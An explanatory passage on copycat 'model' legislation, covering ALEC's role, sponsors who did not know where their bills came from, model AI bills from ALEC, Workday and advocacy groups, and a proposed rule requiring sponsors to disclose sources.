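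Much of this influence leaves no public record, because a lobbyist who gives a legislator a finished bill usually does not have to report it. Michael Squires, one of the journalists on the 2019 investigation, called this "influence in probably its purest form" in the National Press Foundation's *How to Report on “Copycat Legislation,” from Abortion to Critical Race Theory* (2022). In Colorado, a legislator relied on a lawyer as an expert witness for ALEC's asbestos bill without knowing that the lawyer worked for the US Chamber of Commerce. The lawyer was also a chairman of the ALEC task force responsible for such bills.

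Bill Meierling, then ALEC's marketing chief, responded in the investigation that legislators control both the first proposal and the final approval, and that voters can remove any who fail to represent them. ALEC also publishes its models, and supporters of model bills say that groups across the political spectrum write them.

A model needs elected sponsors and votes to become law, and a governor can still veto it, as happened recently in Arizona. But voters can judge a sponsor's choice of source only if they know what the source is, and sometimes even the sponsor does not know. The reporters interviewed more than 50 sponsors of copied bills. Half knew they had sponsored a model, while 20 did not know the source or said they had written at least part of the bill themselves. Thomas Murt, a Pennsylvania representative, was "stunned" to be listed as a sponsor of 72 such bills. He had relied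 on short memos that did not say who had written the bills.

ALEC's claim to openness is stronger now than it was in 2017, because it publishes its technology models in full and posts drafts before members vote, which lets outsiders scrutinize them. Pham and colleagues could take ALEC's model AI bill from its website, whereas journalists had to obtain Workday's. ALEC still does not publish how each company voted, so readers can see the final text but not who insisted on a clause or blocked an alternative.

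Other groups commonly write model AI bills too, so an objection to model bills in general applies to theirs as well as ALEC's. The AI Civil Rights Act, a 2024 bill in Congress, follows the Lawyers' Committee's model almost sentence by sentence but omits its title on data security. The ACLU endorsed the bill. Public Citizen and the conservative Ethics and Public Policy Center each have a model law on chatbots for children. The Transparency Coalition also drafts AI bills, and the University of Wisconsin–Milwaukee has a model law on data centers.

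Consumer groups' model bills differ from ALEC's in who approves the text. A consumer group can publish whatever its staff write without a vote by legislators, so ALEC can fairly claim that elected officials scrutinize its drafts more. But ALEC also lets companies vote on rules for their own industry, while a consumer group normally gives no vote to the companies that might have to obey its bill. Hertel-Fernandez found virtually no other group that offers businesses both this drafting power and a large membership of legislators.

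The Workday bill comes closer to what critics fear than any of ALEC's AI policies do, because a company reportedly wrote and promoted rules for the kind of software it sells, and the public learned of the text through the press. The number of similar bills then fell from five in 2024 to one in early 2025. Pham and colleagues think news coverage and organized opposition may partly explain the drop.

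A legislature could make such discoveries routine by requiring each sponsor to name any outside group that supplied a bill's text. The rule would apply equally to ALEC, Workday and the Lawyers' Committee and would cost almost nothing, but sponsors could easily evade it. Tommy Thompson, a Wisconsin legislator who later became governor, recalled that he liked to take ideas home from ALEC meetings, "disguise them a little bit" and claim them as his own.
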